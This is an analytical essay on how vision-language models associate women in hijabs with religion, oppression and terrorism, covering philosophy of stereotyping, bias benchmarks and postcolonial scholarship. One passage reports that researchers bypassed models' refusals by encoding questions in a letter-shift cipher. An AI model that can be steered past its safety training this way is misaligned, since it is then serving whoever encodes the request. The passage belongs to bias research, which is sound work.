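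They then pose a dilemma. If stereotypes are generic beliefs, studies of people's numerical estimates can't show that the stereotypes are accurate. If stereotypes are statistical beliefs, they may be accurate but have less influence on how people judge individuals. In an experiment by Khemlani and colleagues (2012), whether people accepted a generic statement about a category predicted their expectations of an unfamiliar member better than their own percentage estimates did, with an effect 53% larger.

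Generic statements also mislead readers. In another experiment, most participants who read an unfamiliar generic statement assumed it was true of more than 90% of the category. Someone could write "Muslims are terrorists" with a few attacks in mind, and a reader who knew no Muslims could take it to mean nearly all of them.

Jussim replies that Bian and Cimpian have no data on how many stereotypes are generic. He also disputes their claim that more people believe "Muslims are terrorists" than "Muslims are female", because the source they cite relies on politicians' remarks and a rise in hate crimes after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A person can also accept a generic statement without meaning "all". Jussim, for example, agrees that "Alaska is cold", though he knows Juneau has warm days.

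He is right that only a survey could support the comparison between "terrorists" and "female". But his Alaska example is about what a speaker means, while the danger with a sentence about Muslims is what readers conclude from it. The two cases also differ because Alaska is cold most of the time, whereas almost no Muslims are terrorists.

### Why people generalise from rare dangers

The distinction between mosquitoes and paperbacks draws heavily on the work of the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, who asked why people accept some generic statements on so little evidence. Part of her answer is that warnings are useful. Treating every mosquito as a possible carrier takes little effort and may prevent an illness, so people readily extend a dangerous trait from a few cases to a whole kind.

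Danger alone doesn't make people generalise, though, since a report of an office chair that exploded and killed someone doesn't lead them to say that office chairs explode. Leslie also assumes that people generalise from a single case when they think the members of a kind share an underlying nature, so that one member's act seems to reveal what the others are disposed to do. Many people think of ethnic and religious groups like this, so a single attack by a Muslim can lead them to accept "Muslims are terrorists" even if they know that very few Muslims have ever attacked anyone.

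CLIP can make a similar mistake without any fear of danger or idea of a hidden nature, because its training rewards unusual pairings. It can also learn the mistake from captions written by people who have already made it. Generic sentences in captions don't state how common a trait is, so training on thousands of them doesn't teach a model how rare the trait is.

### What makes a stereotype wrong

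Even if a generalisation about women in hijabs were true, it might be wrong to judge an individual woman by it. The philosopher Erin Beeghly has tried to explain when such judgements are wrong.

Beeghly (2021), in *Stereotyping as Discrimination*, defines stereotyping a person as judging them by their real or apparent group membership. The definition doesn't require the judgement to be false or unkind. In one example, a summer camp counsellor called Beeghly's six-year-old "he" because the child wore athletic shorts and a cap. On this definition, a model that infers a woman's religion from her scarf is stereotyping her even when the inference is correct.

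Lawrence Blum's *Stereotypes and Stereotyping* (2004) defines stereotypes more narrowly, as false or misleading generalisations that people keep despite most evidence against them. On this definition, "She is probably Muslim" would not be a stereotype if the model stopped making the inference when given evidence against it. One could test this by adding a badge to the photograph that reads "Sister Maria, St Joseph's Convent". A model that still called her a Muslim would show something like the resistance to evidence that Blum describes.

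A popular view is that stereotyping is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) tests this view on two cases. In one, from 1965, the staff of Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, refused to serve anyone who looked gay because the management regarded young gay customers as troublemakers. Protesters asked Dewey's to judge customers by their behaviour. Their complaint would have been fair even if those customers had been rowdier than others on average, so the accuracy of a generalisation doesn't make it acceptable to use.

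The other case is a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery store. She sees someone in a uniform, assumes that the person works there, and expects help. She knows nothing about this stranger as an individual, and any other employee would have done just as well. She has still done nothing wrong, so judging people by their clothes is not always wrong.

Beeghly points out that the child's assumption involved no prejudice, harmed nobody, showed no disrespect and did not reinforce oppression. These considerations distinguish the six statements better than accuracy does. "She wears a hijab" resembles the child's use of the uniform. "She is a terrorist" can harm the woman, insult her and support discrimination against other Muslims.

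In "What's Wrong with Stereotyping?" (2025), a short introduction to a book on the subject, Erin Beeghly writes that wrongful stereotyping involves wrongs that tend to occur in clusters. The book discusses prejudice, harm, disrespect, inequality and limits on freedom, but finds that none of them is present in every case. It recommends working out which cases are wrong through discussion that includes people who have been stereotyped.

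Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, objects that appealing to experience gives no way to settle disputes. If one person finds a stereotype disrespectful and another does not, the appeal is unlikely to persuade either. Giving priority to the groups that have suffered most from harmful stereotypes does not help either, because it assumes we already know which stereotypes are harmful. On Beeghly's broad definition, everyone has been stereotyped.

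The objection is strongest for "oppressed". A woman whose family forced her to cover her hair may think the word describes her life accurately, while a woman who chose the scarf may find it insulting. A photograph can't show whether the woman in it had a choice, which is a reason not to apply the word to her on that basis.

### Asking models to guess a person's religion

Researchers who test models need a rule they can apply to thousands of answers, and their rules often differ from the philosophers' definitions. In *VISBIAS*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) treat differences between groups as a sign of bias. They collected 700 photographs from Google Images, ten for each combination of two genders, five ethnic groups and seven occupations. They asked models to choose each person's income, education, political leaning and religion from a list.

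The choices Huang and colleagues gave for religion were Islam, Christianity, Hinduism and Buddhism. There was no option for other religions, no religion, or "cannot tell", which is the best answer for most photographs. A model could give that answer only by refusing, and they counted refusals as unbiased.

GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer at least 98.8% of the multiple-choice questions. The researchers then wrote the questions in a cipher that shifts each letter three places in the alphabet, which can get around a model's safety training. GPT-4V and Gemini answered the encoded questions, while GPT-4o still refused every time. Two open models, LLaMA-3.2-Vision and LLaVA-v1.6, had answered the plain questions but couldn't handle the cipher.

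LLaVA assigned religions by ethnicity, according to Huang and colleagues, while GPT-4V called people Christian whatever their background. The published figures reveal an exception for GPT-4V. The researchers measured bias with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

divergence = H((P + Q)/2) − [H(P) + H(Q)]/2

where P is the distribution of answers for one group, Q is the distribution for everyone, and H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. If GPT-4V chose another religion for 18 of the 70 Middle Eastern women and "Christianity" for all the other people, this formula reproduces every one of its published figures for religion:

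| Group | Answers other than "Christianity" | Divergence × 1,000, calculated | Divergence × 1,000, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern people | 18 of 140 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Women | 18 of 350 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Men | 0 of 350 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Each of the other four ethnic groups | 0 of 140 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

The other religion was presumably Islam. The hijab is the most likely cue, because the calculation implies that GPT-4V called all 70 Middle Eastern men Christian. Huang and colleagues didn't record who was wearing a hijab, so the published results can't confirm this.

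If those 18 women did wear a hijab, GPT-4V probably gave the best of the four available answers for them. Yet these answers account for all of its measured religious "bias". A model that called all 700 people Christian, including every woman in a hijab, would have scored zero, meaning no bias. The measure detects unequal treatment but can't distinguish a stereotype from cultural knowledge.

Huang and colleagues also asked five chat models and the image generator Midjourney to describe the photographs, then looked for words typical of one group. "Hijab" was typical of Middle Eastern people in the descriptions from all six, "Muslim" in those from LLaVA and Midjourney, and "modesty" in those from GPT-4V and LLaVA. A count of typical words treats all three alike, although "hijab" is a correct description if the pictures show one, while "Muslim" adds a guess about religion and "modesty" can add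 one about motive.

### Letting people decide what counts as bias

In a further test, Huang and colleagues had models fill in forms about invented people and found 370 pairs of answers that went together unusually often, such as an ethnic group and a religion. Three annotators rated each inference from 1 (no bias) to 5 (severe bias), and the team classed an average of 3 or more as social bias.

According to the annotators' instructions, it is biased to infer that somebody who enjoys singing works in business, because the two have little or no correlation, but not to infer that a child is a student, because there is a clear and logical relationship. In these examples, an inference is biased mainly when the evidence for it is weak. By that standard, inferring that someone in a hijab is Muslim would be unbiased, even in a job interview.

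The results therefore include some odd cases, such as a high bias score for the inference that a heterosexual person has the INTJ personality type. That inference is unfounded, but it is hardly a familiar stereotype about heterosexual people.

Other researchers have a language model decide what counts as a stereotype. Howard and colleagues used GPT-4 to pick out stereotypical words from their results, and it missed most of the words that people had marked. Human raters are slower and disagree with each other, but researchers can ask them why they chose a rating. A useful questionnaire would have separate questions on whether an inference from dress is likely to be true, whether it is insulting, and whether it is acceptable for a stated purpose.

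### Ignoring dress

A developer can require a model to ignore headscarves and give the same answer whatever a person wears. A tester can easily check this by changing the clothing and seeing whether the answer changes. This policy is sensible for software that scores job applicants or estimates whether someone is dangerous.

Treating people alike regardless of religious dress can be a mistake. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of a clothing store that forbids its employees to wear anything on their heads. Under US law, the store can refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap but must reasonably accommodate religious practice, such as wearing a hijab, so a model that treats the two as equivalent gets the law wrong.

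The US Supreme Court decided a similar case in 2015, after the clothing chain Abercrombie & Fitch refused to hire Samantha Elauf because her headscarf conflicted with its ban on caps. The company argued that its rule was neutral, but the court held that a neutral rule must give way when a religious practice requires accommodation.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 sets of tests for bias in language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by treating all groups the same. They then wrote eight tests with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half the questions and treats them alike in the other half.

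They score each model in two ways:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

Difference awareness is the share of "different" questions, where the groups differ, that a model answers correctly. It gets the others wrong by picking the wrong group or treating the groups alike. Contextual awareness is the number of correct answers to "different" questions, divided by that number plus the number of "same" questions where the model picks a group when it should have treated them alike. A model that answers 600 of 1,000 "different" questions correctly and wrongly picks a group in 200 of 1,000 "same" questions has a difference awareness of 0.60 and a contextual awareness of 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. Random guessing scores about a third on both.

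The team tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1.0 on two existing fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues tried four instructions to be unbiased on three of the larger models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. The team separately asked Gemini to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China without relying on stereotypes, and its list included Benedict Cumberbatch, a white British actor.

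These results are good evidence against always ignoring group differences, but some of the questions are better evidence than others. Four tests have factual answers, on subjects such as law and the religious makeup of countries. The other four depend on contested values, including support for affirmative action, so a low score there may reflect disagreement rather than error. One of them is based on the assumption that calling a Muslim a terrorist is more harmful than calling an atheist one, because calling a Muslim a terrorist repeats an existing stereotype.

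Wang and colleagues don't report how the models did on the hijab question. All the questions are in text, and a model could know the law on headscarves but fail to notice one in a photograph, or the reverse.

### Describing dress without inferring traits

A developer could instead have the model describe what a person is wearing and add nothing about character, origin or belief. For the woman at the bus stop, it might write "a woman in a black headscarf that covers her hair and neck". A blind user would learn what a sighted person sees and could decide whether to conclude anything from it. An editing tool that followed the same policy would keep the scarf, unlike the portrait tools that replaced hijabs with hair.

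A literal description avoids the worst errors but can leave out something the user needs. A student who uploads the photograph and asks what the garment means should get an answer that mentions Islam. The answer can explain that many Muslim women wear such a scarf for religious reasons without claiming that this woman does.

Descriptions can also be unfair in what they include and omit. Huang and colleagues found that models prominently named the ethnicity of Black and Asian people but mentioned "White" far less often for White people. If a model mentions every headscarf but not what other people are wearing, it presents the scarf as the most important fact about the woman. Describing each person's clothes in similar detail would avoid this.

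### Using dress where it is relevant

The most flexible policy is for a model to use religious dress as information when the task requires it. A model that gives advice on workplace rules should account for the legal protection a hijab may have, and an image editor should distinguish removing a hijab from removing a cap. Neither task requires a guess about where the woman wearing the hijab comes from, how devout she is, or whether anyone oppresses her.

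Getting a model to recognise which tasks these are is difficult. Wang and colleagues instructed models to recognise differences between groups. Difference awareness improved on the tests that involve values, but contextual awareness generally fell, because the models also began to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't. A general instruction to take religious dress into account could likewise lead a model to mention Islam when a user asks only about the bus timetable behind the woman.

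Describing the clothing without drawing inferences from it is therefore the safer default, except for specific tasks such as legal advice or questions about the garment itself. When it's unclear whether religion matters, a chat model can ask the user what the answer is for. CLIP has no way to ask, and a search engine built on it will rank pictures of women in headscarves for the word "terrorist" if someone searches for it.

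## Whether the associations reflect Western views of non-Western women

If a model calls the woman at the bus stop oppressed, or a terrorist, it learned that link from somewhere. One explanation is that it picked up the way Europeans and North Americans have long portrayed women in the Middle East and Asia. The argument has three premises:

1. Western sources present veiled women mainly as victims or as threats.
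2. Vision-language models learn mostly from such sources.
3. The models' associations with the veil follow those sources, and not the women's circumstances or their own accounts.

If all three premises are true, the label is better evidence about the people who wrote the captions than about the woman. The premise about Western sources comes from scholars who studied books, speeches and laws, mostly long before CLIP. They weren't writing about AI, so the other two premises need separate evidence.

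### What the scholars argue

In *Orientalism* (1978), the literary scholar Edward Said examined British, French and American writing about Arabs and Islam. He argued that these writers built a shared picture of "the Orient", which helped Europeans define themselves as its opposite and justify ruling it. The picture stayed consistent partly because writers copied each other. The French poet Gérard de Nerval described villages in Syria with passages taken word for word from a British book about Egypt. Gustave Flaubert's account of an Egyptian courtesan became an influential model of the "Oriental woman", although she never spoke for herself in it.

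Said studied how the parts of this picture fitted together and whom it served, and he deliberately left out how well it matched the real Middle East. A model could therefore repeat the tradition he described and still be right about some things, so comparing a model's associations with women's actual lives goes beyond his method. A study of image generators that borrows his term counts temples and traditional clothes in the images, but these counts don't show where the generators learned to draw them.

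Chandra Mohanty applied a similar criticism to feminist research. *Under Western Eyes* (1988) looks mainly at nine books from one publisher's series on women in the "third world". Most treated women as a single group that existed before any particular society shaped their lives, and many defined that group by its lack of power. The result was an "average third-world woman" who is poor, uneducated, religious and victimised, in unstated contrast to a Western woman who is educated and in control of her life.

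In one example Mohanty criticises, a writer noted that Muslim women veil in some form in five countries, from Egypt to India, and took this as proof that women's sexuality is controlled in all of them. Mohanty accepts the count but not the conclusion, because the same garment can mean different things. During the 1979 revolution, middle-class Iranian women veiled to show solidarity with working-class women. The new government later made the veil compulsory, but photographs from the two periods could look the same.

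The historian Leila Ahmed uses the term "colonial feminism" for a selective concern about women that helps justify foreign rule. Her best-known example is Lord Cromer, who governed Egypt for Britain. *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?* (Abu-Lughod, 2002) retells Ahmed's account, in which Cromer condemned the veil as a sign of oppression but opposed votes for women in Britain, and this kind of feminism did not support the education of Egyptian women.

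The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod saw the same pattern in the American case for war in Afghanistan in 2001. When television producers kept asking her what Muslim women believe, she asked one of them whether the questions would still make sense with "Christian" or "Jewish" in place of "Muslim". Researchers could test a chat model with the same substitution, for example by showing it one picture of a woman in a hijab and another of a woman in a nun's habit, and asking whether each woman chose her clothes freely.

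She also writes that before the Taliban required the burqa, it was the dress of Pashtun women in one region and signalled respectability. For a refugee who sold goods on the street in Pakistan, going without one was a sign of poverty more than of freedom. The woman said that other refugees would tease her if she wore a burqa, because burqas were for "good women" who stayed at home.

The philosopher Alia Al-Saji asks why such facts make so little difference to how people see the veil. *The racialization of Muslim veils* (2010) discusses the 2004 French law banning conspicuous religious signs in state schools. Al-Saji argues that the law's supporters located sexism in Islam, and especially in the veil, which let them think of French society as free of it. They treated oppression as a property of the cloth, much as racists treat inferiority as a property of skin. When students said they had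 chosen the headscarf, supporters of the law took this as bad faith. The official commission publicly interviewed only two women who wore headscarves, on the last day of its hearings.

Al-Saji adds that people in Western countries see high heels as an individual choice and a veil as something a culture imposes. To test whether a model reflects this distinction, researchers could give it pictures of high heels, corsets, nuns' habits and hijabs and compare the scores for "oppressed". If only the hijab scored high, the model wouldn't be responding to restrictive clothing in general.

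### Victims and threats

Most of this scholarship is about the portrayal of Muslim women as victims. Christian missionaries who met in Cairo in 1906 wrote that Muslim women "will never cry for themselves", and Cromer and Laura Bush, then US first lady, also presented them as needing help. The threat in these accounts usually comes from Muslim men.

The two images can also apply to the same woman. *Covering the Face* describes how public debates cast women in face veils as both victims to save and threats to remove from public places. But a hijab leaves the face visible, so findings about face veils may not apply to it. Al-Saji (2019), in *Why we should stop fixating on what Muslim women wear*, lists laws against religious dress in France, Belgium, Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and parts of Germany. These laws don't show which image lies behind them, because a legislator could have voted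 for any of them out of pity, fear or both.

A model could learn to link veils with terrorism from writing that shows only pity for women in headscarves, even though such writing isn't evidence that the writers fear them. In November 2001, Laura Bush said on the radio that the fight against terrorism was also "a fight for the rights and dignity of women". If a news site printed this sentence under a photograph of women in burqas, training on that pair would present CLIP with a burqa and the word "terrorism" together. CLIP's training doesn't require it to identify whom the word refers to.

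Abu-Lughod describes a 2002 invitation from the charity Doctors of the World that showed women in burqas crossing bare mountains, with text saying that "thick veils cover the victims of the war". The charity wanted to help these women, but a model trained on many such pairs of images and text would link burqas with "victim" and "war".

A high score for "terrorist" is therefore weak evidence that the caption writers regarded veiled women as dangerous. Annotators could test this by reading captions that include the word and accompany pictures of women in headscarves, and recording whether the word refers to the woman, to someone else or to an event.

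### Whether Western sources mostly show victims and threats

The scholarly texts are good evidence that these portrayals exist and have had influence, but not that they predominate. Said, Mohanty and Al-Saji chose writings and debates in which they saw a pattern rather than drawing a random sample, so their work can't show what share of Western pictures of veiled women fits that pattern.

The media research is also mixed. American newspapers emphasised abuse when they wrote about Muslim women, which supports the claim about victims. But most of the GIFs that people uploaded after the Christchurch attacks supported the hijab. A large collection of web images probably also contains many scarf advertisements, wedding pictures and family photographs that don't present women as victims or threats.

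Hostile portrayals aren't unique to the West. Social media accounts in India have shared AI-generated pictures of Muslims as snakes, and the regional government of Xinjiang in China banned face veils in 2017. Abu-Lughod notes that Turkey and Iran banned veiling in the twentieth century as part of efforts to modernise. According to *Covering the Face*, some Muslims also treat other Muslims as a separate race.

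Defenders of the argument can reply that some of these attitudes spread from the West. MERIP's *Women and Gender in the Middle East* (1994) summarises Ahmed's argument that this happened in Egypt. She holds that Qasim Amin's *The Liberation of Woman*, published in Arabic in 1899, brought the colonial idea that the veil stood for Islam's inferiority into mainstream Arabic debate. Said warned formerly colonised peoples against applying the same thinking to themselves or others, and Mohanty applied her criticism to urban African and Asian scholars who write about rural women.

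This reply is reasonable where historians can trace the influence, as Ahmed tried to do. As a general rule, it would make the argument impossible to refute, because any hostile picture from Delhi or Beijing could count as Western. Al-Saji uses "West" to mean a cultural construct rather than a place, which makes the argument hard to test for the same reason. Researchers who want to test it need to classify sources as Western by where the publisher is based, before looking at how those sources portray anyone.

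### Whether models learn mostly from Western sources

OpenAI built its search terms for CLIP's training data around words from English Wikipedia, so most of the captions were probably in English. But English captions aren't necessarily Western, since newspapers in Pakistan, Nigeria, India and Malaysia also publish in English, and an English collection would leave out Western sources in French and German. Counting captions by language therefore can't show whether the associations reflect Western views. Web addresses help only partly, because a site ending in ".com" could be based anywhere.

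People who search in other languages may still get associations learned from English captions. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) comes closest so far to testing whether associations depend on language. It tested three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages, including Turkish, Persian, Hindi and Xhosa, a language of southern Africa.

M-CLIP and NLLB-CLIP learned to connect other languages with pictures through translated English captions. M-CLIP replaces CLIP's text encoder with a multilingual one. Its developers trained this encoder to minimise

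‖ f(translated caption) − g(English caption) ‖²

where g is CLIP's original text encoder and f is the new one. If the training works perfectly, the Turkish word for "criminal" gets the same embedding as the English word. It then has exactly the same associations with faces, whatever Turkish speakers write about those faces. NLLB-CLIP learned from about 106,000 image-caption pairs with English captions that software had translated into 201 languages. CAPIVARA-CLIP is a partial exception. It starts from a version of OpenCLIP that had already learned from original captions in many languages, and its developers then trained it further on captions that another model had generated in English and software had translated.

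Al Sahili and colleagues tested the models on about 11,000 FairFace portraits and 4,934 pictures from another collection, PATA. They averaged the cosine similarity between each group's portraits and captions about crime or other traits, then measured the relative gap between groups. They also recorded how often portraits received crime and other negative labels. They report that every multilingual model had more gender bias than its English counterpart.

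The published figures don't clearly support this. The text gives NLLB-CLIP's gender gap for crime in English as 2.58, but one table lists that number under gender and power, and the most detailed table lists it under race and crime. If the detailed table is right, the gender gap for crime was 0.07, far below the 1.19 of OpenAI's English model with the same type of image encoder.

The appendix contains simpler figures, which appear to be the percentages of portraits that received a crime label. These are the results for FairFace in five of the ten languages:

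| Language of the labels | M-CLIP | NLLB-CLIP | CAPIVARA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| Persian | 28.6% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| Turkish | 24.1% | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| Hindi | 29.3% | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| Xhosa | 34.5% | 40.5% | 26.8% |

In Xhosa, which has very little text online, all three models used crime labels much more often than in English. The same happened with the PATA pictures, where M-CLIP's share of crime labels rose from 3.7% to 59.6%. There was no consistent rise in the other languages, and NLLB-CLIP used crime labels less often in Persian, Turkish and Hindi than in English.

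The Xhosa result could mean that English associations spread and grew stronger, but it could also mean that the models process Xhosa poorly. In that case, the embedding of a Xhosa phrase may lie close to those of many faces by accident. A language model also translated the labels, and the team checked only a few of the translations. Testing harmless labels, such as "florist" and "teacher", would help to separate these explanations. If the models also assigned "florist" far more often in Xhosa than in English, the cause would probably be poor processing or translation of Xhosa.

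More crime labels overall don't imply a bigger gap between groups either, since a model could apply them equally often to everyone.

The version of the study published in December 2025 adds SigLIP 2, one of the newer encoders that chat models use. Al Sahili and colleagues report that the encoder picks up the crime associations of English and strengthens them in languages with few captions, such as Xhosa. This is the study's best evidence that English associations can reach speakers of other languages. A Xhosa speaker who searches for pictures may get results that reflect English captions, even if no Xhosa writer made those associations.

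The study doesn't test religious dress, though. Its racial gaps are averages over all pairs of groups, so they don't show how the models treated Middle Eastern people. The study also can't isolate what a model would learn from Turkish or Persian writers. The Turkish and Persian captions used to train M-CLIP and NLLB-CLIP were all translations, and the model behind CAPIVARA-CLIP was trained on many languages at once, including English. Similar associations in two languages could therefore come from the same English sentences.

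### Whether the associations follow women's circumstances

Many Iranian women would object to calling the link between the veil and oppression a Western idea. Pravada's *Muslim women and western feminists* (2024) describes the compulsory veil in Iran as an instrument of "sexual apartheid" and refusing it as resistance. After Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police in 2022, women across Iran burned their headscarves in protest. WLUML's *(Un)Veiling Feminism* reports that Iranian officials have regulated the shape and colour of women's scarves and even the thickness of their stockings. If a model learned to link the veil with oppression from these sources, the association would reflect women's own accounts.

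Most of the scholars who criticise the victim image accept this. Abu-Lughod says people can object to states imposing the veil without treating every veil as a sign of unfreedom. Ahmed came to see the hijab in the United States more favourably after meeting women who wore it to counter stereotypes or affirm their identity. But when critics raised its history as a symbol of oppression, she agreed that it can't stand for empowerment in a place like Iran, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Veil's Revival* (2011).

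Iran and Afghanistan, where the law requires women to wear headscarves, are exceptions, and only about one in fifteen of the world's Muslims lives there. If a model's associations reflected women's circumstances, it would link headscarves with compulsion more strongly in street photographs from Tehran or Kabul than in ones from Jakarta or Toronto. Giving all of them the same high score would wrongly extend the legal situation in two countries to headscarves everywhere.

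But the law isn't the only source of pressure. Marnia Lazreg, a sociologist who grew up in Algeria, urges Muslim women not to wear the veil. In *Questioning the Veil*, Lazreg (2009) examines four reasons women give for wearing it: piety, modesty, protection from harassment and Muslim identity. She argues that each depends on outside forces, including religious men, governments that require the veil or persecute women for wearing it, and prejudice against Muslims. One woman's decision to wear a veil can also make it harder for others to refuse.

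Lazreg's criticism is hard to dismiss as colonial feminism because she is also a leading critic of French rule in Algeria. She described a ceremony that French generals staged in Algiers in May 1958, where French women unveiled Algerian women. In her book on the veil, Lazreg rejects the words "enslavement" and "subjugation" and says that a social scientist can't deny women's agency, though she thinks it fair to question their reasons. So even her criticism doesn't support a model that labels every woman in a headscarf "oppressed".

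A reviewer in *Times Higher Education* objects that Marnia Lazreg, in *Questioning the Veil*, seems to infer how most Muslim women feel from her own experience and some anecdotes, and that she offers no evidence for the psychological harm she describes. By contrast, Abu-Lughod writes about Bedouin women in Egypt who cover their faces in front of older men they respect, and who decide for themselves which men those are. A model that associates the garment with a single judgment can't reflect all of these women's experiences.

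Neither "oppressed" nor "terrorist" yet has good evidence for all three premises. There is good evidence that Western writers portray women in headscarves as oppressed, but the description is sometimes accurate. "Terrorist" is almost never accurate and doesn't match how these women describe themselves, but there is much less evidence that Western sources apply it to them rather than to Muslim men or Muslims in general.

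The reported correlations between CLIP's gender differences and a gender-equality index are weak evidence on whether the associations reflect Western views, even apart from their statistical problems. CLIP could be reflecting real inequality between women and men, or the way people photograph and describe poorer or mainly Muslim regions. Both explanations predict a correlation, because countries with poor records on women's rights also tend to receive more coverage about abuse.

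Mainly Muslim countries with relatively good records on women's rights would provide a better test of whether a model's associations reflect news coverage or actual conditions, because American newspapers emphasised abuse in those countries too. If a model gave women from these countries high scores for "oppressed", the scores would probably reflect the coverage. The photographs would need similar settings, since a model may respond to a poor village or a crowded street.

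### Comparing models trained in different languages

A better test would be to train separate CLIP models from scratch on captions that people originally wrote in Arabic, Indonesian, Chinese and English, using the same design and the same number of image-caption pairs for each. Researchers couldn't use an existing CLIP model to select the data, as was done for LAION-400M, because it would favour pairs that fit what it had learned from English.

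All four models would then score the same pictures, which would show the same women with a headscarf, with a woolly hat and bareheaded, in front of a plain wall. The labels would include words for threats, words for victims and ordinary words such as "teacher". For each model and word w, the effect of the scarf would be

effect = [s(scarf, w) − s(bareheaded, w)] / SD

where s is the average cosine similarity and SD is the standard deviation of that model's scores for the word. Dividing by it makes models with different ranges of scores comparable.

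It is important to compare each woman with and without a scarf, because headscarves are much more common in some collections than in others. Suppose that English and Arabic captions are equally hostile. In both languages, "terrorist" appears in 0.2% of captions on hijab pictures and in 0.02% of the rest, but the Arabic collection contains far more hijabs:

| | English captions | Arabic captions |
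|---|---|---|
| Pictures that show a hijab | 2% | 40% |
| All captions with "terrorist" | 0.024% | 0.092% |
| Frequency with a hijab, relative to all captions | 8.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Frequency with a hijab, relative to captions without one | 10 times | 10 times |

An ideal CLIP model scores a word by how much more often it appears with a given picture than in captions overall. Hijab pictures would therefore score much lower for "terrorist" in the Arabic model, and someone who looked only at those scores would wrongly conclude that Arabic captions are less negative about women in hijab. Subtracting the bareheaded picture's score corrects this because the word's overall frequency cancels out.

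Native speakers should choose the labels. Arabic has separate masculine and feminine forms of "terrorist", so a model might give the masculine form a low score for every image of a woman. Indonesian and Chinese don't make this distinction.

The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Arabic and Indonesian models | Chinese model | English model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western portrayals | Weak effects | Weak effects | Strong effects for "terrorist" and "oppressed" |
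| Prejudice where Muslims are a minority | Weak effects | Strong effects | Strong effects |
| A record of compulsion | "Oppressed" tied to Iran and Afghanistan | The same | The same |
| News about wars and attacks | Strong effect for "terrorist" if such news is common | The same | The same |

The Chinese model is the most useful for distinguishing the influence of Western portrayals from prejudice against a minority. A strong effect in that model would still be ambiguous, because Chinese news sites publish translated reports from Western agencies. Researchers could train another Chinese model without those reports and see whether the effect remained.

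A strong effect for "terrorist" in the Arabic model would count against the Western explanation, but it wouldn't show that Arabic writers are hostile to women in headscarves. Arabic news covers many attacks in Arabic-speaking countries, and women in headscarves often appear in the photographs as victims or bystanders. Removing news pages from the training data would test whether this coverage explains the effect. Testing the prediction about compulsion requires a second set of pictures, taken on streets in several countries, because pictures taken against a plain wall don't show where a woman lives.

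Weak effects in all four languages would be hard to interpret if the collections were small. In the earlier study of faces, only the CLIP models trained on the most data reproduced, to any real extent, people's impressions of who looks trustworthy. The language with the fewest captions, probably Indonesian, would limit the size of all four collections. Researchers should also train several models per language on different samples, to check that differences between languages are larger than differences between models in the same language.

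A clear difference between Arabic and English results could come from the captions or from the choice of pictures. English-language sites may publish more photographs of veiled women in war zones and describe them accurately. To separate the two, researchers could ask people in Cairo, Jakarta, Beijing and Chicago to caption the same photographs, then train a model on each set of captions. Any consistent difference between those models would have to come from the captions.
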